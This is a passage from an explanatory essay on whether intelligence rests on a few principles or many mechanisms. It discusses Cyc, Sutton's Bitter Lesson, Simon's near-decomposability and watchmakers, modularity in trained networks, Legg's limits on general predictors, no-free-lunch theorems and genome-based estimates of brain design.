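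Evolution also reuses solutions. Flies, squid and humans have very different eyes, but all detect light with proteins from the same family. A new brain area could likewise be a modified copy of an old one, and a brain that grew this way might have many parts based on only a few designs. So the argument from evolution is a reason to expect many parts, but it doesn't establish how much they have in common. Marr's rough modularity would also fit the separable-parts view, since parts that evolution can add easily may be parts that people can study one at a time.

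The argument applies less directly to artificial networks, which did not evolve. But training also makes small improvements to what is already there, and it has no general tendency to simplify the network unless the designers build one in.

### The cost of ideal methods

AIXI and the perfect chess player have short descriptions because those descriptions put no limit on computation. Real minds have to act in time with limited resources, so they rely on shortcuts. On this argument, finding the shortcuts is the hard part of building an intelligent machine, and understanding the machine mostly means understanding its shortcuts. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, has predicted that a human-level system produced by training would look like spaghetti code, too tangled for any team of people to follow.

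Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher who studied in Hutter's group, replied that shortcuts can have mathematics of their own. A good example is alpha-beta pruning, which chess programs use. Suppose a program has found a move that guarantees it a draw and is now considering a second move. If it finds a reply that wins for the opponent, it can reject the second move without examining the other replies. With 30 legal moves in every position, looking four moves ahead (two for each side) means examining 30⁴, or 810,000, final positions. If the program happens to look at the best moves first, pruning cuts this to 30² + 30² − 1, or 1,799. Mathematicians can prove both the saving and that pruning doesn't change the program's evaluation of the position.

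Chess programs have also used heuristics in the strict sense, such as counting a queen as worth nine pawns. That value came from experience and is wrong in many positions, and no one has derived it from the rules of the game. The programs that first beat the best human players needed both the pruning and a long list of such heuristics.

The efficiency argument therefore refutes the view that an ideal theory is enough. But it supports the many-mechanisms view only if most shortcuts in real minds are specific to one domain, like the value of a queen in chess, rather than general, like pruning. Limited computing power does not guarantee that. Filan added that people need to understand only the machines they build, which is a smaller task than understanding every possible one. He expects intelligence to have a fairly simple mathematical core, but he does not think that every intelligent system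 must have it, and he acknowledged that his training might have biased him.

### The record of formal theories

For decades, AI researchers took something people do, worked out an idealised version of it and programmed it. If human reasoning had a simple structure, this should have produced the most capable systems fairly often, but it rarely did. Marr, looking back on the field's first sixteen years, thought that the first twenty or so obvious ideas about intelligence had turned out to be too simple or wrong. Today's most capable systems learned their skills from huge amounts of data, and no one wrote down the rules they reason by. People who hold the many-mechanisms view take this history as a sign that the details of good reasoning are as messy as biology.

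There are exceptions. Looking ahead in chess is an idealised version of what players do when they think "if I go there, she will go there". Marr also singled out MACSYMA, a program for manipulating algebraic formulas, as an undeniable success.

A bigger difficulty is that collections of hand-written mechanisms have also done poorly. Marr judged the best-known early programs to be either too simple to be interesting as clean theories or complicated and poor at their jobs. In his essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton interprets the same history as a victory for general methods that exploit more computing power. This history is fairly clear evidence that people are bad at writing down how they think, but it is weaker evidence about how complicated thinking is, because a trained network might have found a clean method that no researcher thought of.

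### Cyc

The largest attempt to write down common sense by hand was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. In *Cyc*, Yuxi Liu (2025) traces the project to two of Lenat's earlier programs. AM, from 1976, started with 115 mathematical concepts and about 250 heuristics. One heuristic was to try a more general concept if it found very few examples of the current one. AM arrived at the prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture but ran out of interesting things to do. Its successor, EURISKO, could also invent new heuristics, but it stalled too.

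Lenat concluded that people don't stall in this way because they can draw analogies from an enormous store of everyday knowledge. He mocked colleagues who hoped to find the "Maxwell's equations of thought", and set out to enter this knowledge into a computer by hand. Minsky, who supported the project, similarly wrote in a later chapter, *Common Sense*, that every child learns millions of pieces of knowledge that seem too obvious to mention, such as that you can pull something with a string but cannot push it. Lenat (1995) gave examples of what his team was entering: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

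Cyc stored each such fact as a statement in a formal logic and answered questions by chaining statements together. Many statements held only by default, so Cyc could infer that a bird flies until a new statement identified the bird as a penguin. Others held only in a particular context, such as "Socrates is alive", which is true in 450 BC but false in 1995. Missing facts caused strange errors. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue would still be a statue after someone melted it, because it contained the fact that bronze stays bronze when it melts, but not the fact that a statue has to keep its shape.

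Lenat expected the typing to be temporary. Once Cyc had enough knowledge, it would learn by reading, and when it had read everything it would run experiments. Around 1990 he predicted that Cyc would be able to learn by reading by 1995. When he died in 2023, Cyc had grown to about 30 million statements, after roughly 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years of work, and it still could not learn that way.

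Cyc did find some commercial use. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for clinical studies. Doctors could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was meant to explain why it chose each patient. According to Lenat, 95 per cent of the statements Cyc used to answer the clinic's questions were already in it before the project began. If that figure is right, it is the best evidence that a general store of common sense was worth having.

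Liu nevertheless judges that Cyc failed, finding no evidence of general intelligence and little in its known applications that conventional software could not have done. The project's secrecy makes the details hard to check, and even Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, who were sympathetic to this style of AI, complained in 2015 that no one had published a systematic evaluation. But Cyc did not meet Lenat's own forecasts, which are a fair test of the project.

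### What Cyc's failure counts against

Lenat's belief that an intelligent system needs a great deal of knowledge about the world has held up well. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram (2023) recalls agreeing with it "wholeheartedly". The difficulty was getting the knowledge into Cyc. It could turn its logic into stilted English but could not reliably turn ordinary English into logic, so people had to keep checking each new statement.

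Lenat also argued that no machine could learn common sense from scratch, because learning happens only at the edge of what the learner already knows. Language models have since learned a great deal of common sense from text, without starting from a hand-written store of knowledge. In his last paper, written with Marcus, Lenat accepted that chatbots such as ChatGPT were often better than Cyc at understanding language.

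None of this refutes the many-mechanisms view, partly because Cyc was an odd test of it. Having many facts is different from having many mechanisms. Lenat had claimed that intelligence needs no sophisticated control structure beyond its knowledge, and he insisted that all of Cyc's facts share one formal language and one overall scheme of categories. But Cyc went from two specialised inference engines in 1986 to about 20 in 1990 and eventually more than 1,100, each fast on a narrow range of problems. The most general engine was so slow that the whole system ran faster without it, and the team switched it off for good in 2010. The efficiency argument predicts this, although Cyc reasoned in an unusually expressive logic, where general methods are known to be slow.

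Language models are a harder case for the many-mechanisms view. They may well contain as many different mechanisms as Minsky imagined, but these came from a training procedure that takes a few pages to describe, not from people adding them one by one. That origin fits the simple-learner view better.

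## Two middle positions: simple learning with complex results, and complexity that separates into parts

The contrast between Cyc and language models fits a pattern that Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, found throughout seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first. Then progress levels off, and a more general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Sutton argues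 that this happens because computation keeps getting cheaper, which favours search and learning, the methods that can use more of it.

The essay's second lesson, which is quoted less often than its advice about research, is about minds. Sutton holds that their contents are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects, other agents or symmetries. These are part of the outside world, which is endlessly detailed. He thinks designers should build in only the methods that let a system find good approximations to that world for itself. This is the plainest version of the simple-learner view, and it conflicts with Goyal and Bengio's hope of building in expectations about how the world is organised. Sutton has since gone further with his "big world hypothesis". According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*,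 the hypothesis is that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must keep updating its approximations. If so, an explanation of what such an agent has learned would soon be out of date.

The history supports the first lesson better than the second, because networks may have learned compact theories that nobody has extracted. Sutton's examples also include some built-in knowledge. He notes that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small detector at every position in an image. This builds in the assumption that a cat looks the same on the left of a picture as on the right, which is a symmetry of space. SimpleFold, which dropped AlphaFold's triangles, suggests that designers can often remove such assumptions if they have enough data to replace them.

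### Understanding the learning procedure

If the contents of a trained network are hopelessly complex, perhaps researchers should explain its design and training instead. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students can understand that code after a course in deep learning. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to those weights. Lillicrap and Kording argue that, for now, the best way to understand a network is through its architecture (how its units connect), its objective (the score that training improves) and its learning rule (how the weights change). They recommend that neuroscientists likewise ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works.

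Their reason is that only some skills can be compressed into a short list of rules. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules in order of priority never loses. Nobody has found a comparable list for Go, although people have written instruction books about it for a very long time. Any short list of the best rules for playing Go well leaves out others that still matter a great deal.

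Everyday knowledge looks even harder to summarise. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. None of these facts follows from the others, and people know about roughly 30,000 categories of object. A gas also contains enormous detail, but physicists can summarise it by its temperature and pressure because its atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose all traces of their past. Each brain cell, however, may be unique and carry traces of events since birth.

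This argument is convincing about facts but less so about mechanisms. Thousands of unrelated facts have no short summary, but a system might store them all in one format and retrieve them by one method. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that someone may find an "intermediate language" that describes trained networks compactly, and that brains, if they are strongly modular, might be easier to understand than artificial networks.

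Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, explain why a learner might do well without finding any short rule. In what they call direct fit, a system with a huge number of adjustable parameters fits itself to a dense sample of experience and handles new cases by their similarity to old ones. They trained a small network, with about 180,600 weights, on 10,000 noisy points from a sine wave between x = −5 and x = 5. On new points inside that range, the network predicted as well as a formula that describes the whole wave with one adjustable parameter, but it failed outside the range.

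They then changed the curve so that it was still a sine wave between −5 and 5 but wandered at random beyond that. After retraining on points from −15 to 15, the same network predicted new points across the whole range, while the sine formula was useless outside the middle. Hasson and colleagues think that the real world is more like the second curve, and that brains, with over 100 trillion adjustable synapses, learn it by direct fit. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* reports simulations suggesting that direct fit is also a workable way of learning to see.

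Brains learn from relatively little data, which is a difficulty for this account of them. Hasson and colleagues cite FaceNet, a face recognition network that learned from 200 million pictures of 8 million people, whereas a person knows about 5,000 faces. They predict that a network trained on only 5,000 people would perform more like a human. *Fitting Elephants* places complex animal brains between the short theories of physics and today's machine learning, because brains have many parameters but only modest training data, and each species inherits part of its circuitry. If that is right, animals learn by a less simple procedure than networks do.

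### What the procedure leaves out

Knowing how something came about does not tell you what it will do. Hasson and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained the same network twice on the same pictures, with the same objective and learning rule, once with correct labels and once with shuffled ones. Both times the network learned to match nearly all the training pictures to their labels, but only the network trained on correct labels could classify new pictures. This difference came entirely from the data. Lillicrap and Kording accept that there is no straightforward way to communicate the data, since a person who heard every picture in a collection described would still not grasp the whole.

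The procedure and a rough idea of the data allow some predictions. Anyone who knew that the first sine network was trained only on values up to 5 could predict that it would be unreliable at 12, but not what it would output there. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 correctly answered 9 in all three trials. Asked for the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. Someone who understood how GPT-3 learned could have expected mistakes in arithmetic, but not that changing the objects from stationery to birds would cause one.

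*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) distinguishes a blueprint, which describes a thing as it is, from a recipe, which describes how to make it. The blueprint of a circle is the set of points at a given distance from a centre, the recipe is to turn a compass, and it is easy to get from one to the other. With a neural network, the only known way to get from the recipe to the finished object is to follow the recipe, and the result is millions of numbers. The recipe is more useful for building the next network, as Lillicrap and Kording say, but anyone deciding whether to rely on an existing network needs the blueprint, or at least a way to read the relevant part of it. People who hold the separable-parts view think that part can be read.

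### Near-decomposability

Simon illustrated near-decomposability with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles in each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building is at nearly the same temperature.

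Over longer periods, a summary of each part is enough, as with the accounts department and the warehouse. Once the temperatures within each room have evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to predict the rest. In a building with 20 rooms of ten cubicles each, 20 readings can replace 200. If minds are like this, researchers can study one part closely and represent the others with a few averages.

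In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's essay, the complexity theorist Paul Cilliers calls this hope a little optimistic. Complex systems also have connections that cut across their divisions, with effects that are nonlinear and hard to predict. Even a connection that rarely carries a signal can matter. For example, a smoke detector may send a signal to a sprinkler system only once in ten years, but that signal can flood the building.

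### The two watchmakers

Simon also argued that we should expect evolution to produce systems with separable parts. He made the argument through a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. Customers keep telephoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch. When Hora is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

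Suppose that the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent each time a watchmaker adds a part, so that the chance of success is q = 0.99. The average number of steps needed to add n parts in a row without interruption is

(q⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − q).

For Tempus, n is 1,000 and the formula gives about 2.3 million steps. For Hora, n is 10, which gives about 10.6 steps per unit. Hora's watch takes 111 units (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the final assembly), or about 1,170 steps. At ten seconds a step, Hora finishes a watch in a little over three hours, while Tempus needs about 6,400 hours.

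Hora is therefore about 2,000 times as fast. Simon estimated 4,000 because he counted only five steps for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten attempts succeed and take all ten steps. The rate of interruption matters much more than this correction. If it falls from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, most of Hora's advantage disappears, because Tempus then needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,120.

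Simon concluded that stable intermediate forms greatly speed up the evolution of complex things. He thought hierarchies are common in nature because they are the complex forms that have had time to evolve. He also cautioned that complex systems without a hierarchical structure may escape observation and understanding, which would make the systems that scientists know well a biased sample.

### Steering a large system

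Another argument for separable parts is that control requires them. A human body has some 40 trillion cells, each containing millions of proteins. If everything in the body affected everything else, a brain could not work out how to move a hand. People can act because a few signals set off reliable chains of events, as when one hormone changes the activity of several organs. On this argument, any large system that pursues goals must have some level of organisation at which only a few things matter, and an outside observer should be able to find that level too.

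The argument makes some modularity likely, but the body's own controls may not be the ones people need. Human bodies presumably regulated their weight well enough when food was scarce, but this did not prevent obesity when food became plentiful. Drugs that imitate a gut hormone have since made weight much easier to control, which supports the argument, although researchers had to find the right signal first. The divisions may also be in unexpected places, because what a part does is not enough to determine how it is built. Fish fins and dolphin flippers do similar jobs, but muscles inside the fish's body move its fins, while a flipper is a modified leg with finger bones inside.

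People who hold the separable-parts view can also accept that a capable mind needs a very long description, because length alone does not make something incomprehensible. Wikipedia has a high Kolmogorov complexity and nobody could keep it all in mind, but it is easy to use because a reader needs only one article at a time. However, its editors wrote it for readers and gave it titles, links and categories. A compressed file of the same text has almost the same Kolmogorov complexity, but nobody could read an article directly from it. Training does not normally reward a network for being readable, so only research on networks can show whether they are more like Wikipedia or the compressed file.

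### Does Simon's argument apply to gradient descent?

Nothing in training corresponds to the telephone calls that made Tempus's unfinished watches fall apart. Gradient descent adjusts all the weights a little at every step, and a half-trained network still works, though it makes more mistakes. Simon's other example, a safe, is a closer match. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a thief who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 are enough. The gradient gives more information than a click, since it shows which way to adjust every weight at once. The clicks help because each dial's correct setting does not depend on the others. Gradient descent does not require this independence, because it recalculates every direction after each step from the current values of all the weights. It can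 therefore build a system whose parts are thoroughly interdependent without the delays that ruined Tempus, so the watchmaker argument gives no reason to expect modules in a trained network.

Kumar and colleagues give an example of such a tangle. They studied small networks that take the position of a point in a picture and give its colour, so that each network draws a single image. One, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked and an evolutionary program produced variations on them. The researchers then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and changing one weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the final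 layer, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways.

This seems to support Simon, because each ancestor of the evolved skull was a finished picture that someone chose to keep, much like one of Hora's stable units. But the two searches also differed in other ways. On Picbreeder, people chose which pictures to keep, the networks grew from smaller ones, and no one had set the skull as a target. Kumar and colleagues suspect that training towards a single fixed objective may be more at fault than gradient descent itself. Their detailed examples are also limited to a few small networks that each draw one picture.

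Gradient descent may also produce separate parts because they take fewer dimensions to represent. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on symbols generated by five hidden processes running side by side. Each symbol was one of 432 combinations, and nothing in the data marked the five processes as separate. Each process had three dimensions, so tracking every combination would take 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately would take only 5 × (3 − 1) = 10. During training the networks' activity settled into about ten dimensions, and larger networks with room for all 242 gave similar results. Even when the researchers linked the processes, so that tracking them separately lost some accuracy, the networks began by tracking them separately and added dimensions later. These data were generated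 by five distinct processes, and it is less clear how often real data separate in this way.

Parts may also exist without being visible in single neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for parts in networks trained on 11 simple cognitive tasks. In one type of network, every set of neurons that served one task also served another. The researchers disabled the set for each of two tasks and measured how cleanly this separated the tasks. Sets of neurons scored 0.00. When the researchers looked instead for combinations of activity across many neurons, the score rose to 0.47, and disabling one combination mainly damaged one task. But they had chosen two tasks with no computation in common and searched for a division between them. To understand a whole network, researchers would also have to find functions they had not thought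 to look for.

Designers can also encourage modularity. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (2026) links it to sparsity, meaning that most values in a network are at or near zero. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) obtained modularity by adding a penalty based on a model of random noise. Simon's reason for expecting modules applies to systems that can fall apart during assembly, so for trained networks the separable-parts view has to rest on the structure of the data and the details of training.

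### Where the four positions differ

The table lists what each position would lead us to expect on six points. These are tendencies, not strict deductions, and some positions share expectations. For example, regular laws of training would fit both the few-principles view and the simple-learner view.

| | Few principles | Many mechanisms | Simple learner | Separable parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Length of a general learner** | Short, even if it must run in reasonable time | Long, with special methods for each domain | Short before learning, very long afterwards | Possibly long, but divisible |
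| **The brain** | A few designs, repeated with variations | Many specialised circuits that evolution added | A few inherited learning rules, with most detail from experience | Regions with definite jobs and limited traffic between them |
| **Vision** | Follows from general principles such as compression | Separate tricks for depth, motion, colour and so on | A general learner acquires it from enough visual experience | Stages that researchers can study one at a time |
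| **Abstract concepts** | A short definition behind the varied uses | A bundle of different rules and reactions | Learnable from examples, with no short definition | A few components, each with its own account |
| **Insides of trained networks** | Compact, general algorithms | Large collections of narrow heuristics | A mass of detail that reflects the training data | Features and circuits that make sense singly |
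| **Regularity of training** | Simple laws that a theory can derive | Skills that arrive separately and unpredictably | Simple laws for overall performance, whatever the contents | Identifiable moments when particular parts form |

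## How complex a general predictor has to be

Mathematicians have proved more about the first row of that table, the length of a general learner, than about any other. Solomonoff induction is a very short rule that can learn any computable pattern, but no computer can run it. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) shows that no program a computer can run is both short and nearly as general.

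Legg studied the simple learning problem of guessing the next symbol in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. A predictor is a program that takes any finite string of these symbols and always stops with a guess, 0 or 1. It learns to predict a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. This standard is lenient because the predictor has no limit on time or memory, it can make any finite number of mistakes first, and nobody has to know when the mistakes have ended. Legg considered only sequences that some program can generate, and measured the Kolmogorov complexity of both sequences and predictors.

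By this standard, a simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a sequence might repeat the same million coin tosses forever. A program that generates this sequence needs about a million bits, because it has to contain the tosses. But a short program that looks for repeating blocks will eventually predict the sequence without error, because it can copy the tosses from earlier in the sequence. This raises the question of whether a short predictor could learn every sequence, or at least every sequence up to some high level of complexity.

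### A sequence that defeats each predictor

Legg ruled this out by showing how to construct, for any predictor, a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. The method runs the predictor on the symbols so far, adds the opposite of its guess as the next symbol, and repeats.

Suppose a predictor guesses 0 at the start and after that always repeats the last symbol. We can build a sequence where each symbol is the opposite of the predictor's guess. The first guess is 0, so the sequence begins with 1. The predictor then guesses 1, so the next symbol is 0. The sequence simply alternates between 1 and 0, but this predictor is wrong every time.

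A programmer could patch the predictor so that it guesses the symbol two places back. The new version learns the alternating sequence and everything the old one could learn. But the same method now produces 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, which the new version can't learn. A predictor that looks four places back can learn that sequence but fails on another.

| Rule for guessing (0 until the rule applies) | Sequences it learns | Sequence it always gets wrong |
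|---|---|---|
| Repeat the last symbol | Those that end in all 0s or all 1s | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 … |
| Repeat the symbol two places back | Also those that end up alternating | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 … |
| Repeat the symbol four places back | Also those that settle into any repeating block of four | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 … |

A predictor that looks for repeating blocks of every length learns all the sequences in the table. The sequence it fails on never settles into a repeating block. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes a more general result by the philosopher Gordon Belot. For several kinds of computable predictor and several standards of success, every predictor can be matched by another that succeeds in all the same cases and in others too, so no predictor is the best.

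Guessing with probabilities doesn't help much, because the sequence can always continue with whichever symbol the predictor rates as less likely. The predictor then does no better than tossing a coin. Legg, Poland and Zeugmann (2008) concluded in *On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* that no computable learner can learn all computable data. Solomonoff induction avoids this limit only because it is not computable, so no program can calculate its guesses and produce a sequence that contradicts them.

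### From one failure to a minimum length

The program that generates the defeating sequence is the predictor itself plus a few instructions for reversing its guesses. The sequence is therefore at most slightly more complex than the predictor. If c is the length of the extra instructions in bits, then

K(sequence) ≤ K(predictor) + c.

Now suppose that a predictor can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits. It cannot learn the sequence that defeats it, so that sequence must have a complexity of more than n. Combining the two facts gives

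K(predictor) > n − c.

If c is 100, for example, a predictor that learns every sequence up to 10,000 bits must itself be more than 9,900 bits long.

The limit is nearly exact, because Legg also described a predictor of only slightly more than n bits that can learn to predict every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits. It runs all these programs side by side and predicts the next symbol using the first program, in a fixed order, whose output matches the sequence so far. Some programs get stuck and never produce more output, and no general method can identify them. The predictor therefore includes the number h of programs that produce symbols forever. At each step, it waits only until h programs have produced enough output. Eventually, these are always the h programs that run forever without getting stuck.

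How complex a predictor must be therefore depends on the sequences it has to learn. To be guaranteed to learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,000 bits, a predictor needs roughly 1,000 bits itself, which is only 125 characters of ordinary text. The theorem rules out a learner much simpler than the most complex sequences it is guaranteed to learn, but it doesn't imply that a general learner must be enormous.

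### What nobody can prove about powerful predictors

The second half of Legg's paper concerns what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Legg found that these include statements of the form "this program learns every sequence of complexity up to n". For any such set of axioms there is a threshold m, and when n is above m, nobody can prove the statement for any program from those axioms, even though it is true for infinitely many programs. Legg estimated m at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms and programming language.

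The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program goes through all possible proofs in order until it finds one showing that some predictor learns everything up to n, and then prints that predictor. The program is short because it contains only the axioms, some code for checking proofs, and the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. If the search succeeded, the program would be a short description of the predictor it printed. But a predictor that powerful has no description much shorter than n bits, so for large n the search can never succeed.

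In Legg's construction for n = 2,000, everything in the predictor is known except h. One value of h makes the predictor work, but no proof can show which one.

The result limits only proofs of a very strong guarantee, that a predictor can learn every sequence up to some complexity. Mathematicians can still prove, for example, that a predictor learns all repeating sequences, and engineers can still test a program on data. Legg inferred that work on very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. Work on neural networks has become largely experimental, but Gödel's theorem is hardly the reason, since nobody was trying to prove that a network had this guarantee.

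### Which sequences cause the trouble

The minimum length applies only to a predictor that succeeds on every sequence up to the limit, including the one constructed to defeat it. The world rarely produces such a sequence. The weather would do so only if each day's outcome were the one to which the model had assigned the lower probability. But a person playing rock-paper-scissors against a program could win every round by consulting a copy of it.

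Legg also proved that the sequences that require a long predictor take an extremely large amount of computation to generate. One short, fixed predictor learns every sequence that some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for the nth symbol, once past a limited number of early symbols. That should cover any process that anyone could simulate in practice. After n symbols, this predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts using the first one that matches the sequence so far. The sequences it cannot learn depend on what Legg called "special information", which a predictor cannot get from any number of observed symbols.

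This predictor is short and general but, like the perfect chess program, too slow to use. After 50 symbols, its next guess could take about 2¹⁰² (5 × 10³⁰) steps.

The argument for a minimum length applies again when running time counts, because reversing a guess takes almost no time. If a predictor makes one guess per second, a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each guess produces about one symbol per second, and the predictor gets every symbol wrong. So a predictor that learns every process up to n bits long, and runs about as fast as those processes, must itself be about n bits long. This version is more relevant to brains and computers, but it still requires success on every sequence in the class. Someone who holds the few-principles view can reply that a mind needs to succeed only in the actual world, which may be much more regular.

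### No free lunch

An older group of results seems even less promising for general learning. The no-free-lunch theorems in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996) imply that all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen cases, on average, if every possible problem counts equally. People often cite these theorems to argue that each kind of problem needs its own specially designed method, which would favour the many-mechanisms view.

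Sterkenburg and Grünwald illustrate the idea with someone who tries to predict each morning whether breakfast will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction methods. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one, so its average error rate across the eight histories is one half. If 1 means tasty, the method that starts with 0 and then repeats the last symbol is always right on 000 and always wrong on 101, the start of the sequence it failed to predict earlier.

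The result also applies to ways of choosing between learning algorithms. Suppose one scientist tests several algorithms on data held back from training and uses the one that did best, while another uses the one that did worst. Across all possible problems, the second scientist wins as often as the first. Wolpert (2020) acknowledges in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that it is hard to imagine any scientist choosing the second approach. Wolpert takes the theorems to show that an algorithm's performance depends on how well it fits the world, so nobody can justify preferring one algorithm without assuming something about the world. Wolpert does not claim that all problems are equally likely.

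Counting every problem equally is itself a strong assumption. It means that after any number of tasty breakfasts, the next is still as likely to be bad as good, so past experience is no help in predicting it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore reject the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but they accept that for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. Legg's theorem supports this weaker claim and adds a measure of how complex the difficult situation has to be.

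### Real data and the preference for simplicity

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real problems are very different from the average possible problem. Almost all possible data look like coin tosses. Fewer than one string in 500,000 can be compressed by 20 bits or more, whatever its length. Real data can usually be compressed much more.

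They showed this with trained networks. A network that predicts labels well can also compress them, because a label to which it assigns a high probability takes few bits to record. On most of the datasets they tried, the compressed labels and the network together took up much less space than the labels alone. They also proved that if the labels are random and the dataset is large enough, no classifier of limited size can do much better than chance. Learning fails on the average possible problem because its labels have no pattern to find.

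Their other experiments suggest that networks share this preference for simplicity. They took tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. Convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs, still learned to predict the labels well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random weights produced simple repeating sequences far more often than coin tosses would. Since these networks had not seen any data, their preference must come from their design and the way their weights are initially set.

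Wolpert's answer to earlier arguments of this kind also applies here. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, point out that Solomonoff induction avoids the no free lunch theorems by favouring structured problems. Wolpert replies that this assumes the world is structured, which is consistent with the theorems. He is right, but Goldblum and colleagues offer evidence for that assumption. Whether one learner can handle many real subjects depends on the actual world, so their evidence is more useful here than an average over all possible worlds.

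The evidence is biased, since people collect and publish datasets in which they expect to find a pattern. Transformers' preference for simplicity also differs from Solomonoff's, because they do a fixed amount of computation for each input, which, as Goldblum and colleagues note, prevents them from carrying out many short algorithms. Data can also be far from random without being simple. A trillion bits might compress to ten billion, which is still far more than anyone could read. The findings are therefore stronger evidence that a learning procedure can be general than that what it learns is compact.

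### Length, parts and memory

Legg's theorem concerns only the length of a program, and a long program may still divide into readable parts, as Wikipedia does. The theorem therefore doesn't show that AI systems must become harder to interpret as they become more capable, though some people who write about AI safety infer this from it. It also gives little support to the many-mechanisms view, because a predictor can be complex in the technical sense without containing many mechanisms. Legg's own nearly shortest predictor is an odd example, since its method takes only a paragraph to explain and almost all of its length is the single number h.

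The theorem also sets a minimum only for the length of the learner's program, and the learner may store much more than that program contains. The predictor that learns a million repeated coin tosses has a short program, but it has to use a million bits from the sequence to make its guesses. In *Inscrutability was always inevitable, right?*, Byrnes (2025) asks whether a fact such as "tires are usually black" would be in the source code of a human-level AI. Code that included such facts would be extraordinarily long, because there are many kinds of tires, some are not black, and black ones get muddy. Lenat's team took this approach with Cyc. A system that learns such facts can start from a much shorter program and still end up with just as much detail.

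A trained network with fixed weights is also a predictor, so the theorem applies to it. If its weights and code compress to a billion bits, there are some sequences much more complex than that which it cannot learn from the text in front of it. The theorem limits what a network of a given size can do, but it does not explain why networks are so large. A network could need billions of bits to store what it has learned about a detailed world, even if the procedure that trained it was short.

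## How much of the brain is specified in advance

A brain also has a starting program and a finished state, and the starting program is easier to measure. Whatever people inherit about how to think has to pass through the genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs of DNA. Nielsen used the genome's size to estimate how complicated the brain's basic design could be.

### Nielsen's estimate

Nielsen put the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees at 125 million letters of DNA. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to specify, and the difference comes to 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of this concerns the brain, so Nielsen assumed half for the sake of argument, which leaves 125 million bits. At about one bit per letter of English text, that equals 25 million words, or some 30 copies of the King James Bible.

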